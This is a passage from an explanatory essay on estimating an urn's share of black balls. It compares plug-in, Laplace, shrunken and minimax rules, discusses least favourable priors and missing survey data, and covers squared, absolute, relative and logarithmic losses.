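Setting the slope to zero gives 2λ = n(1 − λ), so the best weight is n/(n + 2). The guess is then (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. In *Solving a coin-flip l2 mimimax estimation problem*, Mount (2014) shows that no rule of any form has a lower uniform average. His argument is that the guess after r black balls affects only the part of the average from samples with r black balls, and that (r + 1)/(n + 2) minimizes that part.

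| Weight λ, fifty draws | Worst-case expected loss | Uniform-average expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plug-in) | 0.00500 | 0.00333 |
| 0.962 (Laplace) | 0.00462 | 0.00321 |
| 0.9 | 0.00405 | 0.00353 |
| 0.876 (maximin) | 0.00384 | 0.00384 |

Blesch and Eisenhauer compare the plug-in rule with λ = 0.9 and report that the plug-in rule does better on the uniform average. That is correct, but it is a poor argument for the plug-in rule, because Laplace's rule does better than both. The average loss is a parabola in λ, so a player can shrink up to twice as much as Laplace's rule does before doing worse than the plug-in rule. For fifty draws, every λ between 0.923 and 1 beats the plug-in rule on the uniform average, and 0.9 is just outside that range.

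Laplace's rule also improves on the plug-in rule in the worst case, but its gain on the uniform average is only about 4 per cent.

Unequal weights on the urns lead to different amounts of shrinking. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that Mount mentions, puts more weight on lopsided urns. It corresponds to one imaginary draw instead of Laplace's two, so λ is 0.98. A λ of 0.9 would suit a player whose opinion about the urn is worth 5.6 imaginary draws, half of them black. Manski observes that Bayesians have never agreed on a default prior for people who lack a credible one, and that the choice affects the decision.

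### Why no other rule has a better worst case

The calculation of the maximin weight compared only weighted averages of the sample share and ½, but a player with fifty draws could use any list of 51 guesses, one for each possible count. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) derived minimax rules for several problems of this kind in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*. According to *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), a survey of Lehmann's work, they approached the binomial case by looking for a Bayes rule with the same expected loss at every true share.

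Recall that a symmetric beta prior with both parameters equal to a leads to the guess (r + a)/(n + 2a). With a = √n/2 this becomes

(r + √n/2)/(n + √n),

which is the weighted average with λ = √n/(1 + √n). So the maximin weight gives the Bayes rule for this prior, and its expected loss is 0.00384 in every urn.

Any rival rule has a worst-case loss at least as high as its average loss under the prior, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. That average is at least 0.00384, the average for the Bayes rule, because the Bayes rule has the lowest average of any rule. The rival's worst case is therefore at least 0.00384. Since the Bayes rule is unique here, the rival's average is strictly higher than 0.00384, and so is its worst case.

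The proof depends on both the constant loss and the prior. A player who throws away the last ten draws and applies the same formula to the first forty also has a constant expected loss, but a higher one, 0.00466. Ferguson and Kuo, in *Minimax Estimation of a Variance*, estimate θ(1 − θ) instead of θ. A constant-loss rule is again easy to find, but with four draws no prior makes it a Bayes rule, and a slightly different rule has a worst-case loss that is 0.00000047 lower.

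Wald described this as a zero-sum game. The player picks a rule, and an opponent called Nature picks prior weights for the true share to maximize the player's average loss. Evenly mixed urns give the noisiest samples, so Nature favours shares near ½. But if Nature always chose ½, the player would always guess ½ and lose nothing, so Nature has to keep enough weight on other shares to make that guess risky.

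Among symmetric beta priors, the player's lowest attainable average loss with fifty draws peaks at 0.0038, when the prior is worth √50 (about seven) imaginary draws. The lowest attainable loss is 0.0032 under the uniform prior, which is worth two imaginary draws, and 0.0034 under a prior worth twenty. At a hundred imaginary draws it falls to 0.0017, because the share is then nearly always close to ½ and the player can guess accordingly. The prior at the peak puts about 72 per cent of its weight on shares between 0.3 and 0.7, and less than 1 per cent on shares below 0.1 or above 0.9. Statisticians call a prior that maximizes the player's lowest attainable average loss a least favourable prior.

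Only Nature needs to randomize in this game, whereas in many games both sides do. Hodges and Lehmann showed that with a convex loss, such as squared error, a player never gains by randomizing a guess, because replacing the random guess with its average cannot increase the expected loss.

Nature usually has more than one best strategy. With a single draw, the maximin player guesses ¼ after a white ball and ¾ after a black one. The beta prior with a = ½ makes this the Bayes rule, but so does a simpler prior: an evenly mixed urn with probability ½, and an all-white or all-black urn with probability ¼ each. After a black draw, the evenly mixed and all-black urns are equally likely, and their average share is ¾. Hoff explains that the Bayes guesses depend on the prior only through its first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ², and so on), so any prior that shares those moments gives the same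 guesses. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) found similar priors by gradient ascent on binomial problems with one to ten draws, for a family of losses that includes squared error. Those priors put all their weight, in unequal amounts, on a few evenly spaced shares.

### Beyond a single urn

The same rule works for the average of any outcome that lies between 0 and 1, such as a test score or the fraction of a loan that a borrower repays. Hodges and Lehmann proved this without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The guess is again a weighted average, with weight √n/(1 + √n) on the sample average and the rest on the midpoint.

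Hoff gives a short proof. If x is between 0 and 1, then x² is at most x, so an outcome with mean θ has a variance of at most θ(1 − θ). Only an outcome that is always 0 or 1 reaches that limit. The rule's expected loss is

[variance of the outcome + (θ − ½)²]/(1 + √n)²,

which therefore cannot exceed its value in the urn problem. No rival can have a better worst case either, because the urns are among the distributions the rival has to face. Ferguson and Kuo note that both this rule and the plain sample average are admissible in the wider problem.

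The maximin rule depends on the known limits of 0 and 1. If outcomes can be any number and the player knows only that their variance is at most 1, the plain sample average is minimax. Even with the limits, the maximin rule can be a poor choice when outcomes cluster. Suppose fifty scores come from a distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The sample average has an expected loss of 0.0002, while the maximin rule has an expected loss of nearly 0.0008 because it adjusts for far more noise than these scores contain.

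Missing data can also justify shrinking. Manski describes work with Dominitz on surveys in which a known fraction of the population never answers. If that fraction is one fifth, they propose estimating the population mean as 0.8 times the average answer plus 0.2 times ½. This is a shrunken rule with λ = 0.8, and with fifty answers its largest regret is 0.013. The plain average can do much worse. If everyone who answers has an outcome of 1 and everyone else has 0, it misses the population mean by 0.2, for a loss of 0.04. Collecting more answers would not reduce this error, so the weight stays at 0.8 whatever the sample size.

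Even a well-chosen shrunken estimate can be the wrong one to plug into a later calculation, so a player who needs to combine guesses cannot simply combine maximin guesses. Hoff considers guessing the difference between the shares of black balls in two urns, with n draws from each. With fifty draws from each urn, subtracting one maximin guess from the other multiplies the difference between the sample shares by 0.876, while the minimax rule for this problem multiplies it by √(2n)/(1 + √(2n)), or 0.909. If one urn is all white and the other all black, the two maximin guesses are 0.062 and 0.938, and their errors add up when the player subtracts. The loss is then 0.0154, compared with a worst case of 0.0083 for the minimax rule.

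### A prior that depends on the sample size

The least favourable prior changes with the number of draws. It is equivalent to two imaginary draws if the player plans four real ones, about seven for 50, and about 71 for 5,000. The urn contains the same balls in each case, so it is hard to see how this prior could be anyone's opinion about the urn.

Two players with the same evidence can make different guesses because they planned different sample sizes. Suppose both see the same hundred draws, ten of them black. One planned a hundred draws from the start and adds ten imaginary draws, half of them black, for a guess of 15/110, or 0.136. The other planned fifty and adopted the prior for fifty, which adds 7.07 imaginary draws, half of them black. That player then got the chance to draw fifty more and updated in the usual Bayesian way, for a guess of 13.54/107.07, or 0.126.

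One defence of a prior that depends on the sample size, n, is that n can carry information about the true share. In the comments on *The estimate, not the prior* (2007), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a reader mentions having come up with such priors and concluded that they could not be Bayesian. The reply is that such a prior is a joint prior on the sample size and the true share. Researchers choose sample sizes with some idea of what they are looking for, so nobody would expect a ten-person study of something that happens to one person in a million.

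This is formally correct, but the example does not support the maximin rule. In the example, a small sample suggests that the true share is not extreme, while a large one leaves extreme shares open. The least favourable prior does the reverse, since it concentrates more tightly around ½ as the planned sample grows.

A better defence is that the prior was never meant as a belief. Mount describes Nature's distribution in Wald's game as the worst possible one, rather than the objective truth or a subjective estimate, so a bound that holds against it holds in general. For fifty draws, the maximin result is that the rule's expected loss is 0.00384 whatever the true share is, and that every other rule has a higher expected loss for at least one value of that share. A player can accept this without holding any opinion about the urn, so incoherent beliefs are not a valid objection to the rule, though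 the guarantee may still not be worth its drawbacks.

When a sample of 50 balls contains 5 black ones, the plug-in guess is 0.10, Laplace's is 0.115, and the maximin guess is 0.15, which is 50 per cent above the sample share. Someone who started with equal weights on all shares would now see about a 38 per cent chance that the true share is closer to 0.15 than to 0.10. For that person, the average loss given this sample is 0.0019 with Laplace's guess, 0.0022 with the plug-in and 0.0031 with the maximin.

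Evenly mixed urns, where the plug-in rule does worst, are also nearly irrelevant by this point, because such an urn yields 5 or fewer black balls in 50 draws only about twice in a billion tries. Changing only this one guess, from 0.15 to 0.10, would lower the expected loss at θ = 0.1 by 12 per cent. It would also raise the worst-case expected loss by 8 per cent, with the new worst case at a θ of about 0.17. A strict maximin player has to refuse this change, and would do so even if the worst case rose by far less.

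### Capping the worst case

In 1952 the same two statisticians proposed a compromise that allows such trades. As *Erich Leo Lehmann* recounts, the player sets a limit on how far the worst-case loss may exceed the minimax level, then picks the rule within that limit that has the lowest average loss. The average uses whatever prior the player finds plausible, and the limit holds even if that prior is badly wrong.

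For the urn with fifty draws and a uniform prior, Laplace's rule is the best choice whenever the cap on the worst case is 0.00462 or more. Below that, the best weighted average is the one that just meets the cap. Lowering the cap to 0.0045 reduces λ to 0.949 and raises the average loss by less than half of one per cent. Going all the way to the maximin weight cuts the worst case by 17 per cent and raises the average loss by 20 per cent. The first reductions in the worst case therefore raise the average loss much less than the last ones do. A cap of 0.00405 gives λ = 0.9, which is one way to justify Blesch and Eisenhauer's illustrative weight.

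Weighted averages are not always the best rules for this purpose. Suppose the player has four draws and a theory that suggests θ = ½. The player wants a low loss if the theory is right and some protection if it is wrong, so the average to minimize is the expected loss at ½. The minimax loss for four draws is 1/36, or 0.0278, and a player who caps the expected loss at that level has to use the maximin rule, with λ = ⅔. A player with no cap would always guess ½ and risk a loss of 0.25. The results for caps between these two values follow.

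| Cap on worst-case loss | Loss at ½, best weighted average | Loss at ½, best rule of any form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0278 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.0173 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0089 |
| 0.1 | 0.0084 | 0.0042 |

The best rule of any form has a lower loss at ½ than the best weighted average. The loss is lower by 23 per cent at a cap of 0.04, by 43 per cent at 0.0625 (the plug-in rule's worst case) and by half at 0.1.

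The gain comes from treating mildly and extremely lopsided samples differently. At a cap of 0.0625, the best weighted average has λ = ½ and gives guesses of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75 for zero to four black balls. The best rule gives about 0.24, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.76. An evenly mixed urn produces one or three black balls half the time, so moving those two guesses close to ½ reduces the error a lot if the theory is right. It produces four balls of one colour only one time in eight, and those samples matter most for protection against a one-coloured urn. With a cap of 0.1, the player can guess exactly ½ for every mixed sample.

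The cap can also be interpreted as doubt about the prior. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026), which applies the 1952 method to normal data, describes an equivalent problem. The player assumes that the true value comes from the prior with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution, which could be anything, with probability ε. The player minimizes the average loss under the worst such mixture. Each cap corresponds to some ε, and a tighter cap means more doubt. In the four-draw example, the player has confidence 1 − ε in the theory and no opinion about what is true if it fails.

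### What a Bayesian plugs in

The solution to the mixture problem is the posterior mean under the worst mixture, the posterior mean being the average of θ after weighting each value by its prior weight and by the probability of the observed sample. The maximin rule and Laplace's rule are posterior means too. Under squared error this is true of every Bayes rule, because for any guess g,

average of (g − θ)² = variance of θ + (g − mean of θ)²,

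where all three quantities use the posterior weights. The guess affects only the last term, which is zero when g is the posterior mean. Two people whose posteriors have the same mean will make the same guess, even if one of them is far less certain than the other.

A Bayesian with this loss function therefore acts as if the posterior mean were the true share. This is still plugging in an estimate, but one that already allows for sampling error. With a symmetric beta prior, the posterior mean is the sample share pulled toward ½. With other priors, the pull can be toward a different value, or vary from one count to the next, as it does in the four-draw example.

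Manski does not call the Hodges–Lehmann rule as-if optimization, but even that rule comes from treating the posterior mean under the least favourable prior as accurate. He points out that choosing the rule with the lowest average loss, out of all possible rules and before seeing any data, leads to the same actions as updating a prior after the data arrive and then choosing the best action. A Bayesian can therefore update the prior and then choose an action without increasing average loss, provided the update keeps the whole posterior distribution.

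Even when the guess depends only on the mean, the rest of the distribution affects the expected payoff. After 5 black balls in 50, a Bayesian who began with uniform weights guesses 0.115 and expects a payoff of 0.9981, because the posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.044. Someone who took 0.115 to be the true value would make the same guess but expect a payoff of 1.

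## What changes as the sample grows

Nearly every comparison so far used fifty draws. With more draws, the sample share is less noisy, so shrinking has less noise to remove. A player who keeps the weight λ fixed will eventually do worse than the plug-in rule in every urn except an evenly mixed one, but raising λ as the sample grows can keep the player slightly ahead in many urns.

### Keeping the weight at 0.9

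With λ = 0.9 the expected loss is

0.81 θ(1 − θ)/n + 0.01(θ − ½)².

Only the first term depends on n, and it tends to zero as n grows. The shrunken rule's expected loss therefore tends to 0.01(θ − ½)², whereas the plug-in rule's tends to zero. If 10 per cent of the balls in the urn are black, the shrunken guess approaches 0.14 instead of 0.10 as the player draws more balls.

A player who keeps the weight at 0.9 is in effect adding one imaginary draw for every nine real ones, so the imaginary evidence grows even as real evidence becomes plentiful. The player adds 5.6 imaginary draws after fifty real ones and 556 after 5,000.

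| Draws | Half-width of break-even interval | Break-even interval | Plug-in loss at θ = 0.4 | Shrunken loss at θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.262 | 0.238 to 0.762 | 0.00480 | 0.00399 |
| 500 | 0.096 | 0.404 to 0.596 | 0.000480 | 0.000489 |
| 5,000 | 0.031 | 0.469 to 0.531 | 0.000048 | 0.000139 |

In large samples the half-width is about 2.18/√n, so four times as many draws cut it in half. A weight of 0.9 stops helping at 11 draws when θ is 0.1, 100 when it is 0.3, 456 when it is 0.4 and 1,881 when it is 0.45. The rule keeps its 19 per cent advantage however large the sample only if the urn is evenly mixed.

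The sampling distribution narrows around the true share at the same rate as the break-even interval narrows around ½. With 5,000 draws from the 0.4 urn, about 95 per cent of samples have a share between 0.386 and 0.414, a range entirely outside the break-even interval.

### Letting the weight rise

The ideal weight for someone who knows θ has a simple form in imaginary draws. Converting it with m = n(1 − λ)/λ gives

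m = θ(1 − θ)/(θ − ½)²,

and n has dropped out. The ideal number of imaginary draws is 24 for an urn with θ = 0.4, about 5 for θ = 0.3 and just over half a draw for θ = 0.1, whether the player has ten real draws or ten thousand. The corresponding weight approaches 1 quickly, with 1 − λ falling roughly as 1/n.

Laplace's rule, which is best on average when every true share has equal prior weight, follows the same pattern because it always adds two imaginary draws. The maximin rule adds √n imaginary draws, so 1 − λ falls only as 1/√n. The weight λ reaches 0.99 at 198 draws under Laplace's rule and at 9,801 under the maximin rule. Blesch and Eisenhauer use a weight of 0.9 with fifty draws, which is the maximin weight for exactly 81 draws.

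| Draws | Laplace weight | Maximin weight | Plug-in: worst-case loss | Maximin: worst-case loss | Maximin: break-even half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.0625 | 0.0278 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.0250 | 0.0144 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.876 | 0.00500 | 0.00384 | 0.241 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 | 0.208 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.000250 | 0.000235 | 0.123 |
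| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.990 | 0.0000250 | 0.0000245 | 0.070 |

The last column comes from setting the maximin rule's constant loss, 1/[4(1 + √n)²], equal to the plug-in rule's θ(1 − θ)/n. The two are equal when θ is at a distance of

√(1 + 2√n) / [2(1 + √n)]

from ½. Hoff notes that the region where the maximin rule wins gets smaller as n grows. It does so slowly, roughly as n to the power −¼, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many draws.

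Laplace's break-even interval hardly narrows as the sample grows. Its half-width is 0.373 at four draws, where the two rules coincide, and never falls below 0.353. So Laplace's rule has a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for every true share from about 0.15 to 0.85, however large the sample.

The difference comes from how fast the variance removed and the squared bias added fall as the sample grows. Under Laplace's rule, both fall as 1/n², so their ratio stays roughly constant. Under the maximin rule, the variance removed falls as 1/n^(3/2) but the squared bias falls only as 1/n, so the bias gradually comes to outweigh the variance removed unless the true proportion is very close to ½. With a fixed weight, the squared bias does not fall at all.

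The gain from shrinking an estimate can be small even when the interval around it is wide. For an urn split evenly between two colours, Laplace's rule has an expected loss 7.5 per cent lower than the plug-in estimate's with fifty draws, and 0.04 per cent lower with 10,000.

### Counting the gain in draws

Percentages of a very small loss are hard to judge, so it helps to calculate how many draws the plug-in rule would need to do as well as the maximin rule. In an evenly mixed urn, the plug-in rule with N draws has an expected loss of 1/(4N), so it matches the maximin rule with n draws when N = (1 + √n)². For n = 50, N is about 65, so adding seven imaginary draws reduces the expected loss in an evenly mixed urn about as much as adding fifteen real ones.

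At θ = 0.1, the plug-in rule's expected loss after N draws is 0.09/N, which equals the maximin rule's 0.00384 when N is about 23. A maximin player who draws 50 balls therefore does no better than a plug-in player who draws about 23, so more than half the sample is wasted. For any true share θ, a plug-in player needs 4θ(1 − θ)(1 + √n)² draws to match a maximin player who draws n.

| Rule and actual draws | Equivalent plug-in draws, θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.1 |
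|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 50 | 54 | 54 | 47 |
| Maximin, 50 | 65 | 63 | 23 |
| λ = 0.9, 50 | 62 | 60 | 29 |
| Laplace, 5,000 | 5,004 | 5,004 | 4,997 |
| Maximin, 5,000 | 5,142 | 4,937 | 1,851 |
| λ = 0.9, 5,000 | 6,173 | 1,728 | 56 |

In the bottom right entry, where θ = 0.1, a player who keeps λ at 0.9 does no better with 5,000 draws than a plug-in player does with 56. Even with more draws, the equivalent plug-in sample would never reach 57.

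*Deficiency* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1970) defines the deficiency of the weaker of two methods as the number of extra observations it needs to match the stronger. Statisticians had mostly compared methods by the ratio of the sample sizes needed for equal performance, which works well when the ratio tends to a value other than 1. When it tends to 1, the limit does not show which method is better, and the difference between the sample sizes can be more informative.

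Laplace's rule is a good example. Its ratio to the plug-in rule tends to 1 in every urn that contains both colours, but the difference settles at

4 − 4(θ − ½)²/[θ(1 − θ)]

draws. That is a saving of four draws at θ = ½ and a cost of about three at θ = 0.1. Nobody with 5,000 draws will care much about either.

For the maximin rule in an evenly mixed urn, the difference is 1 + 2√n draws, which keeps growing with n. The rule saves 15 draws out of 65 when n is 50 and 201 out of 10,201 when n is 10,000. The number of draws saved rises while their share of the total falls, so the value of the saving depends on which of the two matters to the player.

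### What large-sample equivalence leaves out

As the sample grows, the percentage gap between the two rules' worst-case losses shrinks. The maximin rule's worst-case loss is 23 per cent lower than the plug-in rule's with fifty draws, 6 per cent lower with a thousand and 2 per cent lower with ten thousand. Someone who has a lot of data and cares only about the worst case can reasonably use either rule.

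Even so, the two rules are not equivalent in any particular urn. At θ = 0.1, the maximin rule's expected loss is 1.23 times the plug-in rule's with four draws, 2.13 times with fifty and 2.72 times with ten thousand. The ratio rises toward 1/[4θ(1 − θ)], or 2.78, as the number of draws grows. With ten thousand draws both losses are tiny, about 0.0000245 for the maximin rule and 0.0000090 for the plug-in rule, but a player who takes that many draws presumably cares about small errors.

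As the sample grows, the maximin rule's pull toward ½ shrinks, but only as fast as the sampling noise does. Both guesses converge to the true share. With 10,000 draws from the 0.1 urn, the pull raises the maximin guess by about 0.004 on average, while the standard deviation of the sample share is 0.003, so the maximin guess is typically too high by more than a standard deviation.

At any finite sample size, the two rules give different guesses unless exactly half the draws are black. The maximin rule's worst case also stays strictly better, because the proof holds for every n.

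Manski distinguishes two kinds of consistency. A decision rule is pointwise consistent if, as the sample grows, its regret goes to zero under each possible truth, and uniformly consistent if its largest regret over all truths goes to zero. The plug-in, Laplace and maximin rules are consistent in both senses. The rule with λ fixed at 0.9 is consistent in neither sense, though with fifty draws it beats the plug-in rule over about half the range of true shares.

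A uniformly consistent rule can still be poor. One example that Hoff discusses, named after Hodges, estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n observations. It reports the sample average unless that average is within n to the power −¼ of zero, in which case it reports zero. In large samples, this rule performs as well as the sample average when the mean is any fixed value other than zero, and far better when the mean is zero, so it appears to be an improvement.

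With 10,000 observations, the cutoff is 0.1. If the true mean is 0.05, the rule nearly always reports zero, and its loss is about 0.0025, 25 times the average's expected loss of 0.0001. With a million observations, the cutoff is about 0.032, and at a true mean of half that, the rule's loss is 250 times the average's. The means at which the rule does badly move toward zero as the sample grows, so taking the limit separately at each fixed mean misses them. The rule's largest regret does go to zero, so the rule is uniformly consistent, but its largest regret shrinks much more slowly than the average's.

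### Errors that more data cannot remove

A player who keeps λ at 0.9 could remove the lasting bias by raising λ, but other errors would remain even with unlimited data. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2024) follows the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated statistical problems from identification problems. Statistical problems come from the variability of finite samples and diminish as the sample grows. Identification problems are limits on what even an infinite sample could reveal, and solving them takes stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

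Missing answers are a common identification problem. When a known fraction of the population never answers a survey, *More Data or Better Data* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) puts that fraction of the weight on ½ and the rest on the average answer, as in the earlier example with one fifth missing.

If the true average among people who answer were known, the population mean would have to lie in an interval, with one end for the case where every missing outcome is 0 and the other for the case where every one is 1. Their guess, the midpoint predictor, is the midpoint of the sample estimate of that interval. If P(observed) and P(missing) are the fractions of the population that do and don't answer, its maximum regret with N answers is

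¼[P(observed)²/N + P(missing)²].

Each term comes from a separate worst case, and the two cases can occur together. Sampling noise is greatest when half the answers are 0 and half are 1, which gives the average answer a variance of 1/(4N). The guess of ½ for the missing outcomes has its largest error, ½, when those outcomes are all 0 or all 1.

With 20 per cent missing, maximum regret is 0.16/N + 0.01.

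| Answers | Midpoint predictor, 20% missing | Plain average, 20% missing | Plain average, none missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0164 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.0132 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.0116 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0400 | 0.00025 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.000025 |

The midpoint predictor's maximum regret never falls below 0.01. The plain average reaches a maximum regret of 0.01 with 25 answers if everyone in the population would respond.

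No prediction rule can guarantee an expected loss below this floor. Two populations can be identical among the people who answer, while every missing outcome is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Their means differ by 0.2, but they produce the same samples with the same probabilities. For any guess, the squared errors for the two means add up to at least 0.02. Any rule therefore has an expected loss of at least 0.01 in at least one of the populations, however large the sample.

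The table assumes that the response rate is known. Manski reports simulations in which the researcher estimates it from the sample, and the pattern is much the same. With a true response rate of 80 per cent, raising the number of people sampled from 25 to 100 lowers the maximum regret of the midpoint predictor from 0.0184 to 0.0119, and that of the plain average from 0.0389 to 0.0387.

An assumption about the people who don't answer can lower the plain average's maximum regret more than extra data can. Manski also considers yes-or-no outcomes where the share of yeses among people who don't answer is within ½ of the share among those who do. With 100 people sampled, this assumption lowers the plain average's maximum regret from 0.0387 to 0.0132. The midpoint predictor's maximum regret doesn't change, because its worst case already satisfies the assumption. The plain average is then nearly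 as good as the midpoint predictor, but only for someone who has grounds to believe the assumption.

The other remedy is to get answers from the people who are missing. Dominitz and Manski compare a cheap survey that has missing answers with an expensive one that has none, using the midpoint predictor for the first and the plain average for the second. Suppose an answer costs 1 in the cheap survey, which misses 20 per cent of the population, and 4 in the complete one. Maximum regret is equal at a budget of

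(4 − 0.8² × 1)/0.2² = 84,

which buys 84 cheap answers or 21 complete ones. With a budget of 40, the cheap survey is better, at 0.014 compared with 0.025. With a budget of 1,000, the expensive one is better by a factor of ten, at 0.001 compared with 0.0102. More money favours better data, because the cheap survey soon has little sampling noise left to remove.

The advice to pursue missing answers is older than this formula. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reviewed the methods of Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour. According to Dominitz and Manski, the three statisticians recommended spending far more to interview one person who had refused than to interview somebody new.

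Roll Call's *We should stop asking too much of polling data* (2022) applies the same reasoning to election polls, arguing that an average of polls need not be more accurate than the polls it combines and may be less accurate than a single good one. In the example here, pooling twenty polls of fifty answers each lowers maximum regret only from 0.0132 to 0.0102 if all twenty miss the same fifth of the population, whereas one poll of fifty people with no missing answers has a maximum regret of 0.005.

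Coarse measurement has the same effect as missing answers. If an instrument records only which of M equal intervals an outcome falls in, Dominitz and Manski find that guessing from the interval midpoints has a maximum regret of

[(M − 1)²/N + 1]/(4M²).

With five intervals this is 0.16/N + 0.01, the same formula as for 20 per cent missing data. A finer scale lowers the floor, though Dominitz and Manski warn that asking people for more precise answers may lead more of them to refuse.

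Manski finds one problem in which a larger sample does not reduce maximum regret. A planner divides a large population between two treatments, using a study that shows each person's outcome only under the treatment they received. Outcomes under both treatments have the same known limits. If the planner knew everything the study could reveal, minimax regret would require a particular split, and the sample gives an estimate of it that is right on average. Expected welfare is linear in the split, so random errors above and below it cancel out. One randomly drawn person on each treatment therefore gives the same maximum regret as the whole study population. Manski calls this implication curious. In the urn, errors above and below the true share don't cancel, because squared error penalizes both.

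## How the loss function changes the comparison

When an urn is evenly mixed (θ = ½), shrinking an estimate toward ½ never moves it further from the truth, so the shrunken rule does at least as well as the plug-in rule under any loss that rises with distance. In other urns, shrinking improves some estimates and worsens others. The loss function determines how much weight each change gets, and therefore how far θ can be from ½ before the shrunken rule does worse than the plug-in rule, and how much worse it does beyond that point.

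### Absolute error

Under absolute error, doubling a miss doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it. The table gives the average absolute miss over all 51 possible counts, for fifty draws and λ = 0.9.

| True share | Plug-in: expected absolute error | Shrunken: expected absolute error | Change from shrinking | Change under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0445 | +34% | +70% |
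| 0.4 | 0.0550 | 0.0506 | −8% | −17% |
| 0.5 | 0.0561 | 0.0505 | −10% | −19% |

The percentage differences are about half as large under absolute error as under squared error, mostly because the units change: cutting every error by 10 per cent cuts its square by 19 per cent. Shrinking helps when θ is between about 0.24 and 0.76, almost the same range as under squared error. At θ = 0.24, the expected absolute errors are nearly equal, at 0.0478 for the plug-in rule and 0.0479 for the shrunken one.

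When the loss is absolute error, a Bayesian has to switch from the posterior mean to the posterior median, which minimizes the average loss. After 5 black balls in 50, someone who began with equal weight on every share would guess 0.110 instead of 0.115. The median is lower because the posterior has a longer tail toward ½, which raises the mean more than the median.

### Errors relative to the noise

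A miss of 0.01 is trivial if half the balls are black, but it is a serious error if one ball in a thousand is. One way to allow for this is to divide the squared error by the variance of a single draw, θ(1 − θ), as in the proof that the plug-in rule is admissible. The plug-in rule's expected loss is then 1/n in every mixed urn, or 0.02 with fifty draws. The shrunken rule's is

λ²/n + (1 − λ)²(θ − ½)²/[θ(1 − θ)].

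With λ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.016 at θ = ½, 0.034 at 0.1, 0.26 at 0.01 and 2.5 at 0.001. It grows without limit as the urn approaches a single colour, because the guess never falls below 0.05 while the divisor goes to zero. The same happens with any fixed λ below 1.

The division leaves the break-even interval unchanged but changes the comparisons between urns. Under plain squared error, the plug-in rule did worst on the evenly mixed urn, and pulling guesses toward ½ improved the worst case. Under the new loss, the plug-in rule has the same expected loss for every urn. Because it is also the Bayes rule for a uniform prior, Hoff points out that it is minimax, by the same argument that gave λ = 0.876 before.

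The loss function changes the average over urns just as much. Laplace's rule had the lowest uniform average under squared error, but under the weighted loss its average is infinite, as is that of every fixed λ below 1, because the urns near 0 and 1 contribute too much. A player who wants protection against the worst case must first decide whether an error of 0.05 is equally bad for every urn.

### Logarithmic loss

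Forecasters often have to state a probability and are then scored on what happens. Suppose the player announces g as the probability that the next ball is black, and loses −log g if it is black and −log(1 − g) if it is white. Someone who knows θ does best to announce θ. The expected extra loss from announcing g instead is

θ log(θ/g) + (1 − θ) log[(1 − θ)/(1 − g)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the announced one, weighted by the true share. If g is 0 and the urn contains any black balls, the divergence is infinite, because the player has given zero probability to an event that can happen.

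The plug-in rule estimates the proportion of black balls as zero whenever the sample contains none, and does the same for white balls. In a mixed urn, either estimate incurs an infinite loss. Both samples have a positive probability, so the rule's expected loss is infinite at every θ strictly between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the guess always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the expected loss is finite.

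How much the infinite loss matters depends on the urn. With fifty draws from an evenly mixed urn, the chance of a one-coloured sample is about one in 560 trillion, which is too small to affect the choice of rule. At θ = 0.1, the chance of drawing no black ball is one in 194. At θ = 0.01 it is 61 per cent, so a forecaster who relies on the sample share will usually declare a one-in-a-hundred event impossible.

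Under logarithmic loss, as under squared error, the Bayesian estimate is the posterior mean. Laplace's rule therefore has the lowest average loss under both when all values of the true probability are weighted equally. The zero-count problem is a much stronger reason to use it.

Vos and Wu (2010), in *Estimators for the binomial distribution that dominate the MLE*, avoid the infinity by reversing the divergence:

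g log(g/θ) + (1 − g) log[(1 − g)/(1 − θ)].

The loss now weights each outcome by its guessed probability, so a guess of 0 gives a loss of −log(1 − θ), which is finite. This makes the two rules comparable, but the loss no longer measures how well a forecaster will predict the next ball.

Suppose a sample of n draws from an urn contains r successes. The plug-in guess for the urn's share of successes is r/n, while the Jeffreys prior gives (r + ½)/(n + 1). The second guess can also be derived from the urns for which r is the most likely count. Their shares run from r/(n + 1) to (r + 1)/(n + 1), and the guess is the midpoint of that range.

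Vos and Wu multiply the expected divergence by n and compare the result with ½. With fifty draws, the plug-in rule's result is above ½ for true shares from 0.0096 to 0.9904, and the adjusted rule's is below ½ from 0.0034 to 0.9966. The adjusted rule therefore has the lower expected divergence throughout the range from 0.0096 to 0.9904. With ten draws, the same holds at least from 0.045 to 0.955. These ranges widen toward the whole interval as n grows, but the difference between the two rules' losses shrinks.

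The word "dominate" in the title implies more than this. At θ = 0.001 with fifty draws, n times the expected divergence is about 0.15 for the plug-in rule and 0.83 for the adjusted one. The adjusted rule's loss grows without limit as θ approaches 0, because the rule gives black balls a probability of about 1 per cent even after an all-white sample. Reversing the divergence therefore changes which rule does worse when nearly all the balls in the urn are one colour.

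### Misses beyond a tolerance

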